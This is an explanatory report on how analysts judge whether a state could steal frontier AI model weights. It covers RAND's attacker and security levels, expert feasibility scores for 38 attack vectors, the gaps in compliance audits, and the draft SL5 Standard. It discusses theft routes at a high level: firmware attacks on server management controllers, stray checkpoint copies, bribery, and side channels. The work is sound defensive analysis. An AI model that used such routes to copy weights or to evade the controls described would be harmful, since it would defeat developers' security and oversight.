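# Assessing whether a state could steal frontier AI model weights: supply-chain analysis, insider testimony, and physical and cyber penetration testing

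## What weight theft is, who might attempt it, and what an assessment asks

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an AI model work. A developer uses thousands of specialised chips to run very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network, adjusting the numbers until the network performs well. The weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computing power, and the owner may never find out. Frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their time, may come to matter for national security as well as commerce, so foreign intelligence services have a reason to want the files.

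Outside researchers, government advisers and the developers have tried to judge how well those files are protected against theft. They usually examine an AI cluster, which consists of the linked accelerators (specialised chips), servers, networks, power and cooling that train or run a model, and the building that holds them. They ask whether a given attacker, with a given budget and amount of time, could copy the weights from that cluster without being stopped.

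### The two investigations that shaped the subject

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US nonprofit research organisation. RAND reviewed the literature and interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. It wanted a common scale so that companies and policymakers would understand descriptions of a company's defences in the same way.

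*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes 12 months of work by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They conducted more than 100 interviews with, among others, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they also joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals in visiting a data center that housed AI clusters for a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company).

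Their aim was wider than RAND's. They asked how a US government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks) might work, and how it might fail. The dangers they consider include theft, sabotage, loss of control over the AI, and too much power in too few hands. They discuss the project's strategy, ownership and funding at length, and describe a historic opportunity for America to build the technology. But they don't assume the project will go ahead, and they say the security flaws need fixing whether or not it does. In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo found the report hawkish in tone but read it as taking no side on the project itself. The report is probably best described as a plan for a project that its writers expect the government may want.

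The Gladstone evidence is hard to check. Asterisks replace many passages in the public version, and the authors randomised the length of these redactions so that readers cannot guess the missing words. Most interviewees are identified only by a description such as "former Mossad cyber operative", though a few footnotes give names. Outsiders cannot question these witnesses, and where the decisive technical detail is redacted, they have only the authors' word for how serious the flaw is. RAND's interviewees were also partly anonymous, but the measures and attack types drawn from those interviews are all published, so other specialists can dispute them.

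### Why a copied file is enough, and where the copies sit

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the end product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the research behind them. A thief with the finished weights avoids these costs and needs only computing power for inference (running the model) and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many engineers have to know the architecture, it is small enough to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

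*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts "open" models, whose weights are widely available, with closed ones such as GPT-4 or Claude, which users can reach only through the company's application programming interface (API). Users send queries through the API and receive answers, but they don't receive the weights. The company can monitor the API, refuse requests and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to a thief who has the weights.

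Stealing a model's weights would wipe out the victim's lead in training, but computing power would still limit what the thief could do with them. Harris and Harris argue that Russia, for example, lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model but may have enough machines to run a stolen one. They add that a victim with far more inference capacity could get better results than the thief from the same weights.

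Weights rarely exist in one copy. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect them:

- model training, where the numbers are still changing and the developer saves versions along the way;
- the research environment, where staff adapt and study models that have already been trained at scale;
- internal deployment, for the company's own use;
- public API deployment, which serves customers and has to stay online;
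- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

A forgotten copy of the weights in a research folder is as useful to a thief as the copy in the best-guarded data center. RAND therefore treats consolidating all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for most other protections. An assessment that examines one building and ignores the other places where the weights are stored can wrongly conclude that they are secure.

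The size of the files helps the defender because large files take longer to send out. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier weights ran to terabytes and expected them to grow. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. This is why there is interest in hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, although RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how well such caps would work and how much they would burden legitimate users.

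### Stolen weights, stolen know-how and disabled clusters

Public discussion often runs weight theft together with two other harms, which call for different defences and different tests.

Theft of algorithmic knowledge means the loss of techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that extends the 2024 framework, that across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain per year from the same hardware. This knowledge is hard to guard because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Researchers at frontier labs told Harris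 and Harris that a ten-minute talk between experts could pass on an insight that makes training ten times more efficient, though this is their belief and not a measurement.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of insight security levels, and they accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights to a high level and its know-how to a lower one. The two assets overlap, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. But an employee could still disclose know-how even if no one could steal the weights from the cluster, and a test of the cluster would not reveal that risk.

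A denial attack aims to disable or destroy a cluster and need not copy anything. RAND excluded these attacks from its scope, along with tampering that corrupts a model. Harris and Harris regard the omission as serious, and quote a former operator who thought a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center. They also argue that denial can lead to theft, because a developer racing a rival might lose its most secure site and carry on at a less secure one, where its weights could be stolen. They conclude that nobody in a race can protect weights without also protecting the building from destruction, but concede in a footnote that the argument fails if there is no race, because the victim could wait. Whether an assessment of theft should cover denial therefore depends on the political assumption that developers are racing, and the assessor should state whether they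 make it.

### Who the attackers are, and how the levels work

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. RAND simplified the range of attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart attackers at OC3.

| Attacker | Who falls into it | RAND's definition of the matching security level |
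|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional individual hackers; capable groups making an untargeted or low-priority effort | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
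| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their routine work | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the world's most capable cyber institutions |

No security level guarantees that a theft will fail, and the wording is weaker at the top levels. SL4 is described as likely to protect against most operations, while SL5 can only plausibly be claimed to do so.

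The scale also ranks operations, not countries. The same state may run a routine OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND supposes that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 operations are much larger. The full definition describes roughly 1,000 people who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. Their skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations are years ahead of public knowledge, and they use access that their state has built up over decades.

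Budget figures for state attacks need care because, as RAND points out, a state already owns many of the tools and reuses them. One more operation can therefore cost it far less than developing the same attack from nothing. RAND also assumes that the thief is foreign. Protecting weights is much harder for a developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies on its soil.

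Harris and Harris also object to the scale because intelligence officials told them that states often train or back criminal and terrorist groups, which then use methods that most analysts would expect only from a state. If the officials are right, the line between OC3 and OC4 is less clear than it looks in the table, and a company that stops at SL3 because it fears only criminals may have underestimated them.

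A security level is a claim that certain attackers will probably fail, while its benchmark is a list of measures that experts thought a system at that level would need at a minimum. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could implement every listed measure and still be vulnerable.

### Audits, penetration tests and red teams

Assessors examine a real organisation in three main ways. In an audit, a reviewer compares documents, settings and records with a written set of requirements. An audit covers a lot of ground and is well suited to finding missing controls, but it usually misses weaknesses that the requirements don't cover. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system or building to find weaknesses. Within the boundary the client has set, it can show that a control that looks sound in documents fails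 in practice. A red team plays a chosen adversary and pursues a goal by any permitted route.

To assess a locked door to a server hall, an auditor asks for the access log and the policy on keys, while a penetration tester tries to get through the door. A red team whose goal is to copy the weights may ignore the door and target an employee who already has access. The guards and security staff carry on as usual, so the exercise also tests whether they notice and how they respond. Quick detection matters particularly for weights, since an alarm the next morning is too late to recall a copy that has already left.

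RAND asks for more review and testing at higher security levels (SLs). SL2 requires external reviews. SL3 adds continuing penetration tests, including tests of physical access, and a well-funded, elite outside team with access to design and code. SL4 calls for testers with experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and for attempts to get the weights out.

The Gladstone visit does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Harris and Harris say the operators toured the site, asked who had made the fire alarms and which company had constructed the building, and explained from experience how they would attack it. Their expert opinion about a real site is stronger evidence than opinion about data centers in general, but weaker than a successful break-in.

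All of these methods are better at showing that a state could steal the weights than at showing that it could not. RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap against another, because each kind can be an independent path to the weights. Finding one working path is therefore enough to show that an attacker could succeed. A test that finds no path shows only that those testers did not find one with the time and permissions they had, and the best-resourced states will have more of both.

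### What is publicly known about leading developers

Published assessments doubt that frontier labs could stop a state from stealing their weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. In April 2025 Harris and Harris, citing several researchers, reported that security at frontier labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". They also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. That claim rests heavily on the judgement of former officials, and the public text does not document it lab by lab. A security expert who works with the labs told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already warrant SL4, and that reaching it would take at least one and a half to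 two years.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the claims about the company "appear outdated" and pointed to a security programme overseen by a board committee. The objection is reasonable, since the witness who made those claims had left the company and did not know whether it had since fixed the flaws he described. But the spokesperson cited no security level or test result, so an outsider cannot tell from the statement which attackers OpenAI believes it could stop.

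In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at their lower levels, which are meant to stop opportunists and amateurs, match good industry practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. They expect defenses against highly capable states to include isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, some of which may need government support and years of preparation.

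RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for sites that only run finished models, and argues that developers could build them today with proven technologies. Because the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, the report recommends such sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step it proposes is detailed design and prototyping. In the meantime, the design does not protect a commercial developer that serves millions of customers from ordinary data centers.

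## What experts judge possible: threat lists and feasibility scores

Before auditing a cluster or trying to break into it, testers need a list of attacks worth checking and a sense of which attackers could carry out each one. RAND drew up such a list for weight theft in 2024 and asked specialists to estimate how likely each attack was to succeed. Readers can easily mistake the resulting table of estimates for a rating of real AI companies.

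### How RAND compiled its list

Of RAND's 32 interviewees (the conclusion of its report says 31), 18 had a background in frontier AI: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four independent experts who used to work at such organisations. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The last two specialised in insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, will misuse it.

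Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for the kind of company whose defences were being assessed. They know the systems better than outsiders do, but also have a stake in the answer. No group was made up of specialists in buildings, hardware or suppliers, although some individuals may have had that experience. RAND thanks 18 experts by name but publishes only combined scores, so readers cannot see which group held which view.

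The list consists of attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND collected candidates from the literature and from its experts, then searched for evidence that each had worked in real attacks on digital systems. A vector stayed on the list if it passed any one of three tests:

- RAND found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully;
- most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, as with several attacks on AI software;
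- more than one expert testified that it had happened but that the evidence was not public, as with a few advanced techniques used by states.

RAND found real cases for the vast majority of the attacks on its list. A real case is good evidence that an attack is possible, but it shows only that the attack worked at least once, usually against a target unrelated to AI. Testimony about secret cases is weaker evidence because outsiders can't check it.

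The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. The table below gives one example from each category, with its feasibility scores from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a zero-day (a software flaw the vendor does not yet know of) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
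| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Deliberate backdoors in its algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
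| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels (information leaked by a device's power draw, radio emissions or other physical behaviour) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Attacks through services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

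### From opinions to scores, and from scores to requirements

To produce the scores, RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them tentative figures and invited corrections, then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The table doesn't show a range or how many people commented.

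It also set aside opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. This is sensible, but it probably raises the scores, because one known case can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, while almost no evidence can refute a claim that some state can do it in secret.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND requires countermeasures against any vector that scores above 1, starting at the security level that matches the least capable class of attacker with such a score. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it begin at SL3. Planting a spy among job candidates scores above 1 only from OC4 upwards, so measures against it begin at SL4.

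Applied to all of RAND's scores, this rule makes ten vectors relevant at SL1, five more at SL2, 14 at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. The nine that first become relevant at SL4 or SL5 are the ones a company would overlook if it planned only for criminals and its own employees. Seven of them involve side channels, physical access or human intelligence. RAND's text gives the number of vectors added at SL4 and SL5 as eight, while its table has nine, perhaps because military takeover reaches the threshold only at OC5.

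The 20% cut-off is a judgement call. An attack with a 15% chance of success creates no requirement, yet five independent attempts at those odds have a more than 50% chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. It also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs, and revised the levels in consultation with the experts, so the scores alone do not determine the security levels.

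### What the scores assume

RAND asked its experts to score attacks on an imaginary average technology company with only the security mechanisms that are available everywhere, equivalent to SL1. A developer with better security should be harder to attack in many of these ways, so a 5 in the OC5 column does not mean that a state has an 80% chance against a particular frontier lab. But for vectors that consist of defeating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the defence was in place, so those scores probably apply better to a well-protected site.

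The same assumption limits how useful the scores are for evaluating RAND's own benchmarks. The scores estimate how well an attack would work against a company that has not yet adopted the measures for SL3 or SL4, but not how well it would work after the company adopted them.

An attack also counts as successful in these scores if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when further steps remain. A foothold from which the attacker can move closer counts, but taking over a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not. The chance of a complete theft can therefore be much lower than the score for any single step. If a theft needs three steps and each has an even chance, the whole chain succeeds one time in eight. But an attacker may have several routes, and with five independent routes of that kind, at least one would succeed about half of the time. Real routes are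 not independent, since one careless administrator can open several at once. To estimate the risk to a real cluster, an assessor would have to map the routes through that cluster and judge each step again.

A score combines judgments of whether the weakness exists in the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, the most capable states. These states have enough soldiers, so the low score presumably reflects their reluctance to start a war over a data center. That reluctance could fade if governments came to see weights as vital to their security, and the score would then rise even if nothing at the data center had changed.

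Later work on cyber risk separates some of these quantities. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks in which AI helps the attacker. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the probability of success and the resulting harm. A similar breakdown for weight theft, which these models don't cover, would let readers see whether a low score meant that an attack was difficult or that few attackers would try it.

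The OC3 column covers both criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and each score is for whichever of them is best at that attack, so there may be no single attacker who matches the whole column. For example, an employee may have easy access to a server room that a criminal group can't get into, but have none of the group's zero-days.

The scores also describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking, and all five AI-specific attacks.

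### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

RAND does not publish the spread of opinion for each vector, but it describes the general pattern. Experts differed relatively little on attacks through software, credentials and access controls, which account for 15 of the 38 vectors. They also agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about those at OC4 and OC5.

Responses varied widely on four categories, which contain 18 of the 38 vectors: nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes side channels, wiretaps and reaching networks that have no outside connection (three vectors); physical access (seven); supply chains (three); and human intelligence (five). RAND associates the disagreement with attacks that lie outside digital security, that academics seldom study, or that few attackers use.

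Experts disagreed especially strongly about two attack vectors, side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale. The second is purely digital, and experts otherwise largely agreed about digital attacks. This suggests that their disagreement depended more on how much of the evidence is secret than on whether an attack is digital or physical.

Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the five AI-specific attacks were. Experts also increasingly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though estimates for bribery, extortion and similar methods varied.

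Opinions about defences diverged in the same way. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over details at SL3. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

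When experts disagree this much, a combined score can mislead. If half of a panel rated an attack 1 and the other half 5, the midpoint would correspond to even odds, which nobody on the panel believed.

### Why published cases may understate what states can do

RAND argues that settling such disputes by counting known attacks instead of relying on opinion would systematically underestimate advanced attackers. Intrusions by state-level groups typically last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

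States have also been years ahead of published research. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it as early as 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it by then. RAND expects that capable states now have other methods that outside specialists have not thought of.

Zero-days are hard to defend against because defenders don't know about them. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outside party detecting it. A Chinese law requires people who find these flaws to report them to the state before telling the product's maker. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker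 who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can defeat both.

These are good reasons not to be reassured by the lack of recorded thefts, but they are weaker support for any particular feasibility score. Outsiders cannot check the experts' accounts of secret operations, and secrecy hides failures as well as successes. Known cases will therefore understate how often states attack and how many methods they have, but the share of attempts that succeed could be higher or lower than those cases suggest.

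### The 2026 panel on algorithmic know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated much of the exercise for algorithmic know-how, which they call insights. They consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The team interviewed eight experts individually. The panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks and three in hardware security, but only one in supply chain attacks.

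They checked each candidate vector on five points: whether it directly helped an attacker learn the insights, whether it was feasible, whether it needed its own countermeasures, whether it differed from the 2024 list or needed adapting, and whether security professionals could tell it apart from the others. The result was 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six were new, most of them arising because people can talk about an insight or see it on a screen. The new vectors include former employees, shoulder surfing, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation). They count the other 38 as inherited from 2024, but the two lists don't match item by item. For example, the 38 include seduction, which wasn't on the 2024 list, and omit direct access to zero-days at scale, which was.

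The four categories that divided experts in 2024 now contain 29 of the list's 44 attack vectors, up from 18 of 38. Assessing how well a company protects its know-how therefore depends even more on the kinds of attack that are hardest to judge from published evidence.

The five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add to the measures that protect weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person or system can reveal. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another.

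Human intelligence was the panel's highest-priority threat. Several attacks seemed feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, risks from former employees, and compromised software suppliers. In 2024, by contrast, every human intelligence and supply chain vector scored 1 for amateurs (OC1). The difference may come from what is being stolen, since a careless remark can reveal an idea but not a terabyte of weights. It may also come from the new panel or scoring method, so the higher feasibility is not good evidence that amateurs have become more dangerous.

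Differences in scoring also make the two studies hard to compare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe collecting yes-or-no ratings of whether an attack was feasible, combining them and converting the result to a five-point scale. A middling score can therefore mean that the panel split evenly, whereas a 3 in the 2024 table means a 40–60% chance of success. Unlike in the 2024 study, the experts also rated how well countermeasures would work, and the researchers compared these ratings with the feasibility ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is closer to a test of the benchmarks, although it still relies on opinion.

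The panel also divided by profession. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may have seen attacks the others have not, or they may overrate methods they know well. Either way, the combined result depends partly on how many people from each profession the organisers invite.

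### Would evidence from the field settle the disagreements?

If specialists disagree most about suppliers, insiders, buildings and signal leaks, another round of expert interviews will probably produce the same split. An assessor should instead trace who made the equipment, question the people who work with it, and send testers to the site.

This is a good way to decide what to investigate, but whether investigating will settle the question depends on why the experts disagree. Sometimes the cause is unfamiliarity. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools, or presumed they were infeasible. One example is a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device. A demonstration would probably resolve that kind of dispute in an afternoon.

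Secret capabilities are harder to assess. If testers recover something useful from a server's radio emissions, the sceptics are wrong about that server. But if they recover nothing, someone who believes that states have far better equipment has no reason to change their mind. A site visit also can't show how many zero-days a foreign government holds or whether it would risk an armed break-in.

Some of the disagreement is about whether strict security is worth the disruption, rather than about facts. In the 2026 study, experts who stressed either the need for strict security or the disruption it causes did not generally deny the other. A penetration test could show that a measure works, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept its effect on research.

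Field evidence has an advantage even if this general dispute stays unresolved. RAND's experts estimated an attacker's odds against a hypothetical average company, while an assessor wants to know about one cluster. If testers reach the server hall without being stopped, that site has a real weakness, whatever score the panel would have given it.

An assessor who investigated only the points on which experts disagreed would also miss attacks that need testing or more research. Experts agreed fairly closely that social engineering would usually work, but a company still has to find out whether its own staff would fall for it. They also agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was substantial, and RAND called for more research.

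## What standards, audits and company statements show

Most of the evidence outsiders see about a company's security comes from certificates, audit reports, standards and the company's own written statements. The value of this evidence depends on what the auditor looked for and which attacker the writer had in mind.

### How a compliance audit works

A compliance audit starts from a list of controls, which are safeguards the organisation commits to maintaining. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that passes the audit receives a certificate. SOC 2 is common among US cloud companies and results in a report containing an accounting firm's opinion rather than a certificate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much longer catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which is mandatory for federal agencies and optional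 for private companies.

The company and the auditor agree on the scope, meaning which systems and offices the audit covers. The auditor then reads the policies, interviews staff and asks for evidence that each control operated as described. Examining every account and door would take too long, so the auditor takes samples. If the samples match the policy, the control passes. Otherwise, the auditor records an exception, which the company has to fix or explain.

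Auditors can estimate how often staff follow a procedure by checking a sample, but they are likely to miss the one exception that an attacker needs. Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts, and 50 of them have permissions that nobody approved. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random will find none of the 50 about 78% of the time. If only one account has unapproved permissions, the auditor will miss it 99.5% of the time.

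Auditors also spend much of their effort confirming that a process exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* for auditors of companies that supply AI models. The first task under its audit policy control is to confirm that model assurance policies exist and are under version control. Under the alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors check that routine penetration tests include the AI components. This is useful, but an auditor could confirm it without learning whether the testers got in.

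An audit's result also goes out of date quickly. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, points out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while an AI developer constantly changes its models and moves its data. It calls for automated logging to track changes between audits.

### How restricted access to the weights can pass and still fail

Every list of controls includes some form of the requirement that only authorised staff can read the model weights. To check it, an auditor asks for the policy, the names of everyone with access and the records for a sample of them. The auditor can properly pass the control if each person in the sample has a manager's approval and a reason to need the weights, and logs in with a hardware key as well as a password, and if the company has closed the accounts of people who left.

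A capable attacker can still reach the weights without going through the access system, possibly by taking over a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). Most servers have a BMC, a small computer on the server board that manages the machine and runs even when the server is switched off. Guo and Tomlinson explain that an administrator can use it to change how the server starts and to install firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. They count firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centers because such attacks can bypass many security controls and survive reinstalling the operating system.

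The attacker may also find a copy of the model that the audit didn't cover. Developers save checkpoints during training to resume after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. It finds that existing standards do too little to control access to the systems that store checkpoints. If the company's inventory lists only the finished weights as a protected asset, the auditor has no reason to ask who can read the checkpoint folder.

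Finally, the attacker can use a genuine account by hijacking an employee's session or bribing the employee. The log will then show an employee opening a file they are allowed to open.

A stricter control closes some of these routes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Cryptography or software enforces the rule, so one stolen account isn't enough to carry them out. But an auditor would assess this control in the same way, by reading the configuration and sampling the approvals. Finding out whether anyone can bypass it requires an actual attempt.

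### Security documents written for AI clusters

Until recently, AI data centers had only general-purpose security standards to follow. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no standard specifically for AI data centers and recommended writing one in phases, starting with current best practice. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still described these sites as lacking established standards. Three documents from 2026 begin to address this lack.

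| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, February | How well common security standards fit a single-owner data center that trains frontier models | Shared sites; sites that run finished models for users | Finds no consistent, proven basis for assessing such sites |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March | 43 controls in 10 families, for measures that take years to prepare | Most controls from existing high-security baselines; measures specific to misaligned AI | Attempts to get data out, at intervals the organisation chooses; checks on a sample of accelerators |
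| Guo and Tomlinson, July | Threats to the computing environment: access, management, computation and storage | Site perimeter, building, power and cooling, suppliers, staff | Testing and monitoring from the design stage onwards; no specified penetration test or red team |

A data center can hold security certificates and still protect weights poorly, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis of widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Most of these standards assume that important traffic crosses the site's boundary, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between accelerators inside the boundary, on networks with no inspection points. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with that traffic. Outside classified settings, the standards also rarely recommend enough protection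 against signals leaking from equipment.

The foundation considers many of the old standards' controls essential and recommends an overlay, a supplement that adapts an existing catalogue to a particular kind of system. The overlay would start from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and add protection for checkpoints, BMCs and accelerator networks. In the meantime, developers have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centers or invent their own controls, so two companies' claims to have passed a security review may not be comparable.

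### The SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard is such an overlay, and the only one of the three documents that sets requirements against a defined attacker. Its target is SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, wrote it so that developers could reach that level by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only preparations that a company can't make at short notice, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip design.

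Thiergart and colleagues consider a lab close to automating its own AI research. They want to protect the models' inputs and outputs and the research software as well as the weights. They also cover sabotage and loss of availability, which RAND left out in 2024.

Under their design, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit within one building and may run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. AI models that carry out research would run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

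The most important control for weight theft is a hardware cap on data leaving an enclave, a kind of measure that RAND's experts disagreed about. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief. They set no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the attacker is willing to wait. They state their assumption that the weights are much larger than the useful output that has to leave the enclave. A company that needed to send out a lot of output would have to raise the limit or find another control.

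This control is easier to verify than a rule about who may read a file, because a tester can measure the highest speed the device allows and calculate how long it would take to transfer the weights out. But the measurement covers only that connection. The standard requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which is a legitimate way for large files to leave the building, so an assessor would also have to examine how staff handle the media.

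The same rule conflicts with how companies want to train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft linking data centers over dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model in near real time. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and acknowledges that this may make training across sites infeasible. It lists the problem as an open question, along with whether even two encryption devices from different suppliers could protect a long-distance link from a state.

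The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff, with more vetting and monitoring at each level. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they doubt it is enough. They suggest that developers may need help from the state, because a company can't consult the records that a government uses to check for foreign intelligence ties.

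No developer can buy hardware today that meets the whole standard. The draft calls for accelerators that can block their host server from accessing them, even when an attacker controls that server. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to do this, and commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The researchers urge developers to negotiate with suppliers while chips are still being designed.

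### How the SL5 draft would check compliance

SP 800-53 puts penetration tests and red-team exercises in its family of assessment controls. The SL5 draft contains nothing from that family, so a company that followed only the published draft would not have to conduct either. But an overlay adds to a baseline, and the complete version will build on the US military's requirements for classified cloud systems, so the omission doesn't mean that the draft's writers consider such tests unnecessary.

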